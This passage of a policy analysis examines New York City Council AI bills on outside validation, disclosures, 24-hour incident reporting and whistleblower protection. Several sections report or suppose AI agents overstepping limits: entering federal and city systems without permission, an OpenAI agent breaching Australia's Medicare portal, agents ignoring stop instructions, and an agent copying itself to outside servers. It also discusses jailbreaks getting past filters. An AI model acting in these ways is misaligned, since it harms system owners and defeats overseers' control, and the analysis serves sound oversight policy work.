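That is a good reason to postpone penalties but a weaker one to postpone audits. Validators could begin by publishing what they tested and what they found, and Cyber Command could later turn the methods that work into requirements. Waiting for standards might take a long time, since companies have little reason to agree on them until somebody has to follow them. The risk in starting early is that the first rough measure becomes the official one, as the impact ratio did for the city's bias audits.

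Even with good standards, the city would need enough people who can apply them. Assessing a frontier model takes skills that AI companies pay very well for, and AlleyWatch asks who would qualify as a validator and who would certify the validators. Suppose 20 organizations could complete 500 assessments a year between them. If the bill covered 10,000 products, the first round would take 20 years. Companies would not wait that long, so firms with little expertise would probably fill the gap with quick, cheap validations. If the bill covered 50 products, the first round would take about five weeks. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the shortage depends mostly on how broadly the Council defines AI.

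Demand would attract more validators over time, but the penalty might drive some away. A small nonprofit evaluator could hardly risk a $1 million fine over one client's 40 agents. Validators could make clients promise to cover any fines, but the penalty would then give validators no reason to be careful. The Council could forbid such promises and limit the penalty to validators that act dishonestly or recklessly.

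The cost would be hardest on small firms, because a validation may cost about the same however many customers a product has. A $60,000 validation would cost $6 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers in the city and $2,000 per customer for a company with 30. AlleyWatch expects founders to block New York customers, delay launches there or never sell there, leaving businesses with fewer tools and a market dominated by large companies. It does not expect founders to leave New York, since the bill would apply to their sales in the city wherever they moved.

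Menin's point about public trust doesn't address the problem of firms that cannot afford their first validation. The Council could help them more by letting small firms rely on the validation of the model they build on. It could also exempt small firms whose products make no important decisions, but it should not exempt firms for their size alone, because a firm of 14 people can write the software that screens tenants for half the landlords in Brooklyn.

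A validation could also make people trust a product too much. Suppose a validator sends a chatbot 3,000 test questions and gets no dangerous answers. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the validator can be 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below 3 ÷ 3,000, or one in 1,000. If New Yorkers send the chatbot a million questions a day, it could still give nearly 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, but somebody attempting a jailbreak will look for questions the validator did not think of.

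Knowing that a rate is below one in 1,000 is still useful if it could otherwise be one in ten. The Council could reduce false confidence in validation by requiring validators to publish what they tested, for how long and with what access, and by giving every validation an expiry date. Companies would also have to keep monitoring their products after release, since real users will always try more things than a validator can.

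The last objection is to requiring any approval before sale. Gioino recalls that in 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate to regulate his industry, but by 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval to release AI would be a disaster. Under Intro 2602, a private validator would give the approval, although a city agency would set part of the test. Tomkowitz argues that the requirement could still work as a pre-deployment approval system and create barriers to useful, low-risk technology.

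He is probably right about low-risk tools. If scheduling software gives an employee two shifts at once, a manager can fix it, so finding the fault after release does little harm. A delay before sale is easier to justify when the harm would be severe and hard to reverse, such as the theft of a medical database or an agent copying itself onto other computers.

The Chamber's alternative has two parts, and the Council could accept one without the other. Tomkowitz would limit the bill to clearly defined high-risk applications. This would ease most of the other objections, since covering fewer products would require fewer validators and standards. But a list of applications would miss general-purpose models. A list of sensitive uses such as hiring, housing and health care would not have included the agents that broke into computer systems in 2026. The bill would also have to cover models whose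 capabilities make them dangerous, whatever their developers sell them for.

Tomkowitz would also replace mandatory approval with "a risk-based assessment and documentation framework". This gives up much more. He recognizes that third parties have a valuable role but does not say that one would carry out the assessment. If the company assesses itself and keeps the paperwork, customers again have to rely on its word. Investigators could still use the paperwork after an accident, and executives might hesitate to sign something false, which is probably enough for a scheduling tool. But the arguments for an outside check still hold for the most capable models and the most consequential uses, and the Council could keep validation for those while adopting the Chamber's narrower scope.

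### What makes an auditor honest

A validator that depends on its client for income has a reason to approve the client's product. Local Law 144 lets employers or vendors choose and pay their auditors, and the results they have posted look suspiciously good. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there already had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers left some plants under that system and, for a randomly chosen group, changed several things together:

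- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plants no longer paid them.
- They sent other technicians to measure pollution again at some of the plants.
- Later in the trial, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and were much less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution. That result matters most for the Council because the purpose of validation is to change what companies sell. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't fully show how much each one contributed.

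Intro 2602 relies on a $25,000 penalty to keep validators honest, which works only if someone is likely to discover a false report. Suppose a validator earns $60,000 a year from a client and the city rechecks one validation in 50. The expected penalty for approving a bad model is $25,000 ÷ 50, or $500. Even on Menin's per-agent reading, with 40 agents, it is $1 million ÷ 50, or $20,000, a third of the fee. The city could recheck more often, but it would also help to remove validators' incentive to please their clients, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

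The accounts of Intro 2602 do not specify who would choose and pay the validator. The state's verification bill (New York State Senate, 2026) at least defines a verifier as someone other than an affiliate of the developer, which would stop a company from using its own subsidiary. That rule would not have helped much in Gujarat, where the problem was that the plants chose and paid their auditors.

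The Gujarat system would need changes before it could work for AI. A technician can go back to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit, but two competent validators might ask a chatbot different questions and reach different conclusions in good faith. The city would therefore need at least some standard tests and a saved copy of the version the validator examined. Random assignment also requires several qualified auditors. If only three organizations could assess a frontier model, the city would often have to check whether the one it drew had recently worked for the developer or a rival.

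### What a validator would need to see

An honest validator can still miss serious problems if the company shows it too little. With only a customer's login, it could make some progress on most of the matters in the bill but would learn almost nothing about the data.

| Matter to assess | What a validator could test as an ordinary user | What it would need from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Very little | Training data, or a fair sample of it, and records of where it came from |
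| Bias | Whether answers change when only the person's name changes | Results for real users, broken down by group |
| Decision outputs | Errors on questions with known answers | Records of past decisions and how they turned out |
| Privacy | Whether the model repeats personal details when asked | What personal data went into training, and how the company stores conversations |
| Security | Whether known jailbreaks work | A version with its outer filters off, details of internal defenses, and records of past incidents |

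The version without filters is useful because a filter can hide a dangerous model. If the filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests, a short test may find nothing, but an attacker who gets around the filter would face no other safeguard. Testing the model without filters would let the validator see how it responds in that case.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Training data can contain private information, and a competitor or a foreign government could use stolen weights. Each copy held by a validator is another that could be stolen. Validators could reduce that risk by working on the company's own machines, though they would then depend on the company to set up the tests fairly.

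Validators can't answer some questions without inside access to the developer. Suppose a developer says that AI is barely speeding up its research. Whether that is true matters for safety, because faster progress leaves less time to find a new model's dangers. A validator with only a customer's login could test the finished model but could hardly check the developer's claim. With the company's internal records, it might find that AI was already doing much of the research.

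None of the five matters listed in Intro 2602 would clearly lead a validator to ask how much AI is speeding up AI research. Cyber Command would have to add that question, and the validator would have to look at the company's research as well as its product.

Even after giving full access, the company might control what the public learns. In this example, it could redact the validator's best evidence, arguing that publication would help other developers. This would be plausible because a method for speeding up AI research would be valuable to competitors, and a faster race could make the dangers worse. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers would have no way to check. The conclusions of a validator that had seen the evidence would still deserve more weight than the company's word alone.

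The Council could require validators to send Cyber Command an unredacted report and take the final decision about redactions away from the company. The state's verification bill would do part of this by having the verifier judge whether a developer's redactions were justified. If Cyber Command received the full reports, it would hold some of the industry's most valuable secrets. It would have to protect them as well as the companies do and would need staff who could understand them.

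## The bills on disclosure, safety claims and incident reports

Outside validation is expensive because somebody has to test every product. Three other bills in the package would require less of companies. They would mainly have to share what they already know, with customers under Intros 2603 and 2599 and with the city under Intro 2601. A company could disclose something alarming and keep selling, so these bills can work only if somebody reads the disclosure and can act on it.

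### What each bill would require

According to AlleyWatch's one-sentence description, Intro 2603 would require certain disclosures about AI tools and ban false or misleading safety claims. Tomkowitz discusses Intro 2603 and Intro 2599 together in the Chamber of Commerce's testimony, so by elimination Intro 2599 is the chatbot bill. Intro 2601 is probably the bill on incident reports. Tomkowitz pairs it with Intro 504 and mentions incidents before deepfakes, and in the pairs that can be checked against AlleyWatch's list, he names the subjects in the same order as the bills.

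The chatbot bill seems to be the work of Council Member Frank Morano, a former talk-radio host. TALKERS's *NYC Councilman Morano Pushing Chatbot Privacy Bill* (2026), which came out the day after the hearing, gives no bill number but lists what Morano wants chatbot providers to do:

- tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI
- give users access to their own chat logs
- meet data security requirements
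- get adult users' consent before training AI on their conversations
- limit the use of conversations for advertising and behavioral profiling
- protect minors more strongly than adults

| | Intro 2603 | Intro 2599 | Intro 2601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must tell | Companies that offer AI tools | Chatbot providers | Companies with city contracts |
| What | Certain facts about the tool; no false or misleading safety claims | That the user is dealing with AI; the user's own chat logs | AI safety incidents |
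| Whom | Apparently customers or the public | Users | Apparently the city; receiving agency not reported |
| When | Not reported | Not reported | Within 24 hours |
| Penalty | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Known from | AlleyWatch, Tomkowitz | Tomkowitz; TALKERS, if Morano's bill is Intro 2599 | Chen, Tomkowitz |

The value of Intro 2603 depends on which facts it requires companies to disclose. Buyers in 2026 would learn almost nothing from a notice that a product uses AI. A hospital would find it much more useful to know that a product gave dangerous medical advice in, for example, 2% of test cases, especially if competing companies had to publish the same measurement.

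### Safety claims

The ban on false safety claims partly repeats existing law. The city's Consumer Protection Law already prohibits deceptive practices in sales to consumers, so DCWP could probably act now against a company that lied to the public about its chatbot's safety. Intro 2603 could add protection for business customers, such as a bank buying AI agents, because the existing law is about consumer goods and services. The bill could also cover claims outside advertisements, such as those in the safety reports companies publish with new models.

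A safety claim can be true but misleading, which makes it harder to police than a plain lie. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with crimes, because it refused 990 of 1,000 such requests in a test. But when the company wrapped the same requests in a well-known jailbreak, 400 of them succeeded. A buyer who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the product's safety. The bill's ban on misleading claims should cover this example, but the agency enforcing it would need a way to find out about the second test.

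A claim like "the safest AI on the market" is harder to police, since courts tend to treat vague boasts as opinions that no sensible buyer relies on. A company could respond to the ban by replacing its figures with such boasts, or by saying nothing about safety. The ban alone would therefore mostly create risk for companies that publish details, which is a good reason to put it in the same bill as the required disclosures.

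### Chatbots and the option of a human

A customer who learns that "Amy" in the chat window is software may have no other way to get a refund. DCWP has proposed a separate rule that addresses this problem more directly than a notice would. Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that businesses would have to disclose that their customer service is automated and let the customer talk to a person. The system would have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner". It could not keep sending people to menus that do not answer their questions, or give them irrelevant or incorrect information.

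The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. A company with three violations would owe $5,075, a small sum for a large retailer. But if each badly treated customer counted as a separate violation, 1,000 customers would cost the company about $3.5 million.

The proposed rule covers customer service in which technology handles all or "substantially all" of the communication. It applies regardless of the software used, so an old-fashioned phone menu could count, but it leaves out chatbots that people use for homework or companionship. It also has a weakness similar to the one in the hiring law. A business could have an employee type a greeting and then argue that technology did not handle substantially all of the conversation.

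Samuel Levine, DCWP's commissioner, told reporters that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city and that "every jurisdiction" should copy it. The rule doesn't need a Council vote because DCWP based it on the Consumer Protection Law. The agency scheduled a hearing for November 19, and companies would get a transition period once the rule took effect.

Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026) describes a state bill, A. 3411-B, that would also require notices on generative AI systems. By June 25, both houses had passed it, but Governor Hochul had apparently not signed it. If the state bill, Intro 2599 and the DCWP rule all took effect, an online shop with a chatbot could owe its customers three overlapping notices. The Council could avoid this by accepting one clear notice for all of them.

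Most of Morano's other provisions are privacy rules, which would probably do more for users than the disclosure rules. A person who has told a chatbot about an illness may care more about whether an advertiser can use the conversation than about seeing the word "AI". His consent rule would overlap with Public Advocate Williams's Intro 708, which deals with training on personal data more generally. Morano justifies acting now by arguing that society took decades to develop rules for radio and television, while AI can learn and act with less human involvement.

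### Why voluntary disclosure falls short

Economists have argued that markets can bring out the facts without a law. Suppose four companies sell AI agents, and in a standard test the agents ignore an instruction to stop 1%, 3%, 6% and 10% of the time. Buyers know that the average is 5% but cannot tell the companies apart. The companies at 1% and 3% publish their results because they beat the average. Buyers can then work out that the two silent companies average 8%, so the company at 6% publishes as well. Buyers can then tell that the one company that hasn't published is the worst.

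This works only if buyers notice what a company has left out, and if there is a standard test. Without one, each of the four companies can choose a test on which it does well, and buyers can't compare the results. A law that specified the test, the number of attempts and the form of the answer would make the results comparable, even if it didn't require any company to improve its product.

Voluntary disclosure works less well for accidents, because publishing one rarely makes a company look good. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These reports were useful to everyone who has to defend a computer system. But OpenAI wrote the descriptions itself, and a rival with just as many incidents could look safer by not publishing them. Requiring all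 companies to report incidents would remove that advantage.

The Council would do better to require companies to disclose things they can count, such as how often a model failed a given test or how many times an agent entered a system without permission, than to ask for the likelihood of a catastrophe. EPIC noted that none of the company representatives at the Council's October hearing could quantify that likelihood, so a law requiring them to report it would only get guesses.

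City agencies would be among the main beneficiaries of disclosure. An agency choosing between two AI products has staff who compare bids, and it could refuse to consider a vendor that left the disclosure form blank. Someone who wants help with a cover letter will not vet vendors this way. Professional buyers, regulators, insurers and journalists are therefore the most important readers of a technical disclosure. Individuals still benefit if these readers make companies change their products.

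### The case against more notices

Few people read notices. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of about 48,000 households on the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the license agreement, and most of those left too quickly to have read much of it. The Cornell students who searched for bias audits often failed to recognize one, even though they were trying hard. A safety disclosure behind a link at the bottom of a page would probably get no more attention.

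This objection is very strong against long documents written for the general public. It is weaker against a short statement shown when someone is making a decision, and it hardly applies to a report sent straight to a regulator. Researchers and reporters can also read a document on behalf of thousands of people who won't read it themselves.

Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets. If a company had to list the sources of its training data or publish the hidden instructions its chatbot follows, competitors could copy work that took years. The Council can mostly avoid this by requiring companies to disclose results instead of methods. A competitor learns little of commercial value from reading that a model failed 2% of a medical test, though the company may dislike publishing it. If an official needs to know the method, the company can file it confidentially.

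The security risk is more serious for incident reports. If an AI agent got into a city database through a flaw that the database's maker had not yet fixed, publishing the report the next morning would show other attackers how to get in. Security researchers facing the same problem tell the software's maker first and often wait about 90 days before they publish. The city could likewise keep a report confidential until the flaw is fixed, then publish a summary. Without a publication deadline, though, the city could use confidentiality to bury embarrassing reports, including those about itself.

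Tomkowitz also objects to the broad definitions in Intros 2599 and 2603, which he thinks may cover ordinary business communications and common customer assistance tools. Examples include an email program that suggests the next few words, a store's website that answers "Where is my order?" from a script, and a program that translates a landlord's letter into Spanish. If all of these need an AI notice, New Yorkers will see dozens a day and start ignoring them, including the one on a chatbot that gives medical advice.

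The Chamber is right about this. The Council could fix the problem by requiring a notice only when a reasonable person might think they were dealing with a human, or when the software's answer could affect someone's health, money or legal rights. That would exempt the email program and the order tracker, though the translated letter might still need a notice if it was about an eviction. Validation and disclosures about dangerous capabilities should instead depend on what the model can do.

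### What people do with AI disclosures

Disclosure can greatly change people's behavior. In a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive a sales call from either a human or a voice chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot revealed what it was. A chatbot that did not reveal this sold as much as the company's proficient salespeople and four times as much as the inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

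It is less clear whether the customers were better off. They were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable, although it was selling as competently as before. Prejudice against machines may have led some to turn down a product that suited them, while others may have had a good reason not to discuss their finances with software. Either way, customers cared that they were dealing with a chatbot, and a company with so much to lose has a strong reason to hide it.

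In the experiment, sales fell less when the disclosure came late in the conversation, so if Intro 2599 required disclosure without specifying when, companies would have a reason to save it for the end. Sales also fell less among customers with experience of AI, so the drop would probably be well below 80% today, when chatbots are familiar.

Labels seem to have less effect when people are judging an argument than when they are choosing whom to deal with. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that AI wrote it, some were told that a human expert did, and some saw no label. Participants mostly believed the labels, but the message shifted opinions by about as much in every group. A notice on a chatbot may therefore lead some people to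 ask for a human without making the rest any more skeptical of its answers.

Neither experiment tested the kind of safety disclosure that Intro 2603 might require. The closest local evidence comes from New York City's 2008 rule requiring chain restaurants to post calorie counts. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2011) compared Starbucks purchases before and after the rule, using Boston and Philadelphia as controls. Calories per transaction in New York fell by 6%.

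That is a modest effect from a nearly ideal notice. The menu showed one number for each item, in the same units, where customers were already looking, and they could switch to a smaller muffin on the spot. Those conditions would be hard to match in an AI safety disclosure, so the Council should probably expect individual customers to respond less, and rely on professional buyers for most of the effect.

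### Free speech and required notices

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. When a government compels a private party to deliver a message, courts usually apply a test that few laws pass. They are much more lenient when the message is a factual commercial disclosure, under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*.

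Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. The advertisement left out that they might still owe court costs, and Ohio disciplined him for the omission. The Court upheld that part of the discipline. It reasoned that a seller has little constitutional interest in keeping back a fact about his own services. Under the test that courts have drawn from the case, a required disclosure is generally lawful if:

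- it is purely factual and uncontroversial, and concerns the seller's own goods or services
- it reasonably relates to a legitimate government interest, such as preventing deception
- it is not unjustified or unduly burdensome

New York City has already won under this test. In 2009 the federal appeals court that covers New York upheld the city's calorie rule, although the restaurants were not deceiving anyone and objected to the emphasis on calories. But in 1996 the same court had blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. It held that consumer curiosity, the interest Vermont had relied on, was not strong enough on its own.

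The most relevant recent case concerns a 2025 New York State law. It requires businesses that set individual prices from customers' personal data to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued, arguing that the notice would make a harmless practice, one that often produces discounts, sound sinister. In October 2025 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, applied *Zauderer* and dismissed the case. He reasoned that the statement was true of every business that had to display it, and that it was not controversial in the legal sense just because some customers might dislike what they learned.

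A required notice that a customer is talking to AI looks even safer legally. The notice is true, takes one line, and keeps customers from mistaking AI for a person, which Luo and colleagues showed they care about. Judge Rakoff's decision does not bind other judges, but the calorie ruling binds the trial courts in New York.

Some possible disclosures under Intro 2603 would be legally riskier. A company could reasonably object to printing "This product may endanger humanity," because that is a prediction over which experts disagree, unlike the number of times a model failed a specified test, which is a fact about the product. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to notices about abortion that California required pregnancy centers to provide, partly because the subject was controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court on the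 West Coast blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the reports would probably force companies to reveal opinions on contested political questions.

A requirement to explain how a chatbot handles "harmful" political content could fail for the same reason. The Council can reduce this risk by asking for counts and test results, and by stating the harm each disclosure is meant to prevent. Keeping the notice short and letting companies add their own explanation would also help.

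The ban on misleading safety claims is less of a constitutional problem, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. But AI companies also publish noncommercial speech. An employee's essay arguing that AI will probably turn out well is an opinion on a public question, even if the company hosts it. The ban would be easier to defend in court if it covered only factual claims about products the company sells.

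### Reporting incidents within 24 hours

Intro 2601 has the broadest support of the three bills. AlleyWatch opposes much of the package but calls incident reporting reasonable, and Tomkowitz supports transparency about AI incidents in principle. Chen reported a 24-hour deadline, which is a third of the time the state normally allows frontier developers.

The deadline means little unless the bill also specifies when the reporting period begins. Suppose a contractor's AI agent breaks into a city database at 6 p.m. on a Friday. The contractor's monitoring software raises an alarm at 9 a.m. on Monday, and engineers confirm the cause at 3 p.m. on Wednesday.

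| The clock starts at | The report is due by |
|---|---|
| The break-in | 6 p.m. on Saturday |
| The alarm | 9 a.m. on Tuesday |
| Confirmation | 3 p.m. on Thursday |

If the deadline is counted from the break-in, the contractor misses it before knowing about the break-in. If it is counted from confirmation, a contractor can delay the deadline by investigating slowly. The state law's starting point, when the company has good reason to believe there has been an incident, is probably the best. Here that would be when the alarm goes off, or soon after if the software often raises false alarms.

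The bill also needs to define "contractor." The city pays nonprofits to run homeless shelters, and one that uses an AI program to take notes may have no security staff and might not recognize an incident. The city also buys some software through resellers, which may never hear about an incident at the developer. The bill could address both cases by requiring contractors to include the reporting duty in their agreements with AI suppliers, so that the company with the information has to pass it on.

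Someone at the city also has to read the reports. Cyber Command would be the natural recipient for reports of a break-in, but not for a report that a benefits chatbot wrongly told 500 people they do not qualify. Most complaints about hiring software never got from the 311 hotline to DCWP, which suggests that the city should name one place to receive all the reports and test that they arrive.

### The Medicare breach

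One 2026 incident shows both the value of a reporting deadline and the limits of this one. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

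The breach happened in June and the warning came in September, so the delay was at least two months. During that time the government could not check what the agent had seen, look for the same weakness in other portals or decide whether to warn patients. The damage turned out to be small, but officials could not have known that before they learned of the breach.

If a 24-hour rule had covered OpenAI and required it to notify the victim, the government would have received a first warning within a day of OpenAI learning of the breach. That would have eliminated most of the delay if OpenAI knew in June, but almost none of it if OpenAI discovered the breach only while going through old records in September. A reporting deadline does not make a company monitor its agents, so the city would also need to require companies to keep and review logs.

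Intro 2601 would probably not have covered the case. It would apply to OpenAI only if the company held a city contract, or if the bill also covered contractors' suppliers. Some city offices use ChatGPT, but they may have bought it through another firm or signed up for ordinary accounts. Even if OpenAI held a contract, the incident had nothing to do with work for New York, so the bill would have to cover everything that goes wrong with a contractor's AI anywhere in the world. That would be an unusually broad condition for a city contract.

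The report would have gone to New York rather than to the Australian government. City officials might have used it to check their own health portals, since an agent that can get into one government's website may get into another's. Australia would have benefited only if New York passed the warning on. A national law or an agreement between governments is better suited to passing on such warnings.

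A more troubling gap is that if an AI agent from a company with no city contract broke into a city hospital's computers, its developer would apparently have no duty under the bill to tell the city. The agents that entered federal agencies' systems this year did not need permission or, presumably, a contract. The Council could also require any company that learns its AI has entered a city computer system without authorization to report it. This would go beyond the city's role as a customer, but the city would be protecting its own property. If a company kept the intrusion secret anyway, officials might have to depend on one of its employees to report it.

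### Time to check the facts

Tomkowitz objects that reporting timelines should leave "adequate time to verify facts and assess materiality", that is, to judge whether the incident is important. Early accounts of a computer break-in are often wrong. A few hours after an alarm, a contractor may learn that an employee set it off while running a test. If it has to file a complete report within 24 hours, it may blame the wrong system, worry people whose data is safe, or send in pages of guesses to avoid a fine.

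Federal securities rules show what the Chamber's approach might look like. Since 2023, listed companies have had to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. Waiting for that decision makes sense for investors, because a false alarm can move a share price and a few more days seldom matter to them. A city agency whose database is open to an intruder benefits from earlier notice, because it can change passwords or disconnect a server on suspicion alone and loses little if the suspicion proves false.

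Incident reporting rules usually split the report into stages. The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires operators of important services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that notification. The early warning does not have to explain the cause.

In New York, a first notice could fit on one page and state what the contractor noticed and when, which agency's systems or data might be involved, whether the AI is still running, and whom to call. The contractor would mark anything it had not confirmed. The full report, covering the cause, the harm and the repairs, could come weeks later.

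Splitting the report would also save work. Suppose contractors have 100 suspected incidents in a year, and five turn out to be real. If a full report takes 20 hours, reporting everything in full would take 2,000 hours. Sending a one-hour notice for each suspicion and a full report for each real incident would take 200. Cyber Command would still get 95 false alarms, about two a week, which seems acceptable in exchange for hearing of the five real incidents within a day.

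For the 24-hour deadline to work, the Council would have to protect contractors that make honest mistakes in their first notices. If the city could fine a contractor for such a mistake, or treat the notice as an admission of fault, lawyers would remove anything useful from the notices. The bill could let contractors correct or withdraw a notice without penalty and fine only those that knew of an incident and did not report it. That would meet most of the Chamber's objection without changing the deadline.

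## Protecting employees who raise safety concerns

When a company hides a dangerous AI incident, the city may learn of it only if an employee or contractor speaks up. One of the ten bills would protect those who do. Even critics of the package like the idea. Tomkowitz, who opposes most of it on behalf of the Chamber of Commerce, supports protecting "good-faith reports of legitimate public safety concerns", and AlleyWatch calls such protection reasonable.

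The bill is Intro 2604, 2606 or 161. Published descriptions add little to Tomkowitz's phrase and omit who may receive a report, which kinds of retaliation the bill would ban and what a punished worker could recover. Those details matter because New York State already has a fairly strong whistleblower law, and a vague city law might add nothing to it.

The word "legitimate" could also discourage early warnings. Suppose an engineer notices that an AI agent has copied files to an unfamiliar server. The agent may be trying to escape, or it may be running an undocumented backup. If the law protects her only when the danger turns out to be real, she has a good reason to wait until she is sure, and by then the warning could be useless. Protecting any report based on a reasonable belief would let her come forward right away.

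### The former employees

The demand for protection goes back to OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused to sign, although he estimated that his equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. After the story, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It also released most former employees from the promise.

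The next month, 13 current and former AI workers published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Whistleblower Network News presents it as a response to the agreements. Eleven of the signers had worked at OpenAI, and six stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization
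- let employees discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that the company's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Five senators then wrote to Sam Altman demanding information.

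On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), counted 169 million views of the posts within five days. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) had earlier put their audience at 100 million people.

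Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, and Kanchwala wrote in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that his stock options would have vested two months later. This sacrifice makes it harder to claim that he spoke out for financial gain. But people who leave a company early usually lose their unvested options, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take what its workers had already earned. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic fired, sued or threatened Coxon.

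Anthropic's leaders mostly agreed with Coxon. Dario Amodei wrote, as paddo quotes him, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). At least one senior employee could therefore criticize his company in public while working there. Generalizing from this case would be a mistake, because a company has much more reason to be gracious when the public is watching than when an unknown contractor complains about a skipped test.

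Coxon appeared at the Council's October hearing at Menin's request (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). According to Izaguirre, Coxon said that releasing a product quickly and fixing it later works for a photo-sharing app but not for the most powerful technology ever built.

Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified that "misaligned" AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, could be a greater threat than China's rapid progress, The Chief reported. His testimony challenged a common argument against slowing AI development. Kokotajlo, who now runs a group that forecasts AI's development, completed the panel.

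There is no public evidence that Google retaliated against Turner. Kokotajlo faced a threat to his equity because he refused to sign an agreement, not because he reported a danger. Coxon gave up options by resigning, and no whistleblower law would have compensated him for them. A ban on punishing people for their reports would therefore have done little for any of the three, though a ban on gag agreements would have helped Kokotajlo.

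That doesn't weaken the case for the bill, because all three had already left when they testified, and current employees have the most to lose. In a statement Chen quotes, Menin said whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard". She also invited current employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially. Whether they can do so safely depends mostly on state law.

### What New York law already protects

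Section 740 of the New York Labor Law protects people who work for private employers of any size, including former employees and individual contractors. An employer may not punish a worker for telling a supervisor or a public body about a practice that the worker reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law also protects workers who refuse to take part in such a practice and workers who testify about it to a public body that is investigating it. Public bodies include courts, government agencies and elected local bodies such as the City Council.

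Until January 2022, the law protected only workers who reported an actual violation of law, and the violation usually had to endanger the public. Since then it has also protected workers who are mistaken about the law or who report something legal. The main complaint in the right-to-warn letter was therefore already out of date for employees in New York, though not for the much larger number in California.

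A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue. The court can order the employer to reinstate the worker, pay lost wages and benefits, and cover the worker's legal fees. It can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000, and can award punitive damages if the employer acted willfully or maliciously. Retaliation includes threats and actions that would damage a former employee's chances of finding other work.

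The city has its own whistleblower law, section 12-113 of the Administrative Code, which is meant to protect the city government from corruption and waste. It covers city employees and employees of companies with city contracts worth more than $100,000. They can report corruption, crime, conflicts of interest, gross mismanagement or abuse of authority to certain elected officials or to the Department of Investigation, the city's anti-corruption agency. A contractor's employee can report only misconduct connected to the city contract.

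Three imaginary workers show where the two laws stop.

| Worker | Section 740 | City whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer in Manhattan reports that her company hid an incident the RAISE Act required it to disclose | Protected if she reasonably believes the company broke the law | Protected only if the case involves a large city contract and a listed kind of misconduct |
| A contractor in Brooklyn reports a legal plan to release a model that gave good instructions for making a nerve agent | Probably protected, because the danger is specific | Probably not protected |
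| A researcher in San Francisco reports either of these things | Probably not protected | Protected only if the company has a large city contract, and even then the law's reach is doubtful |

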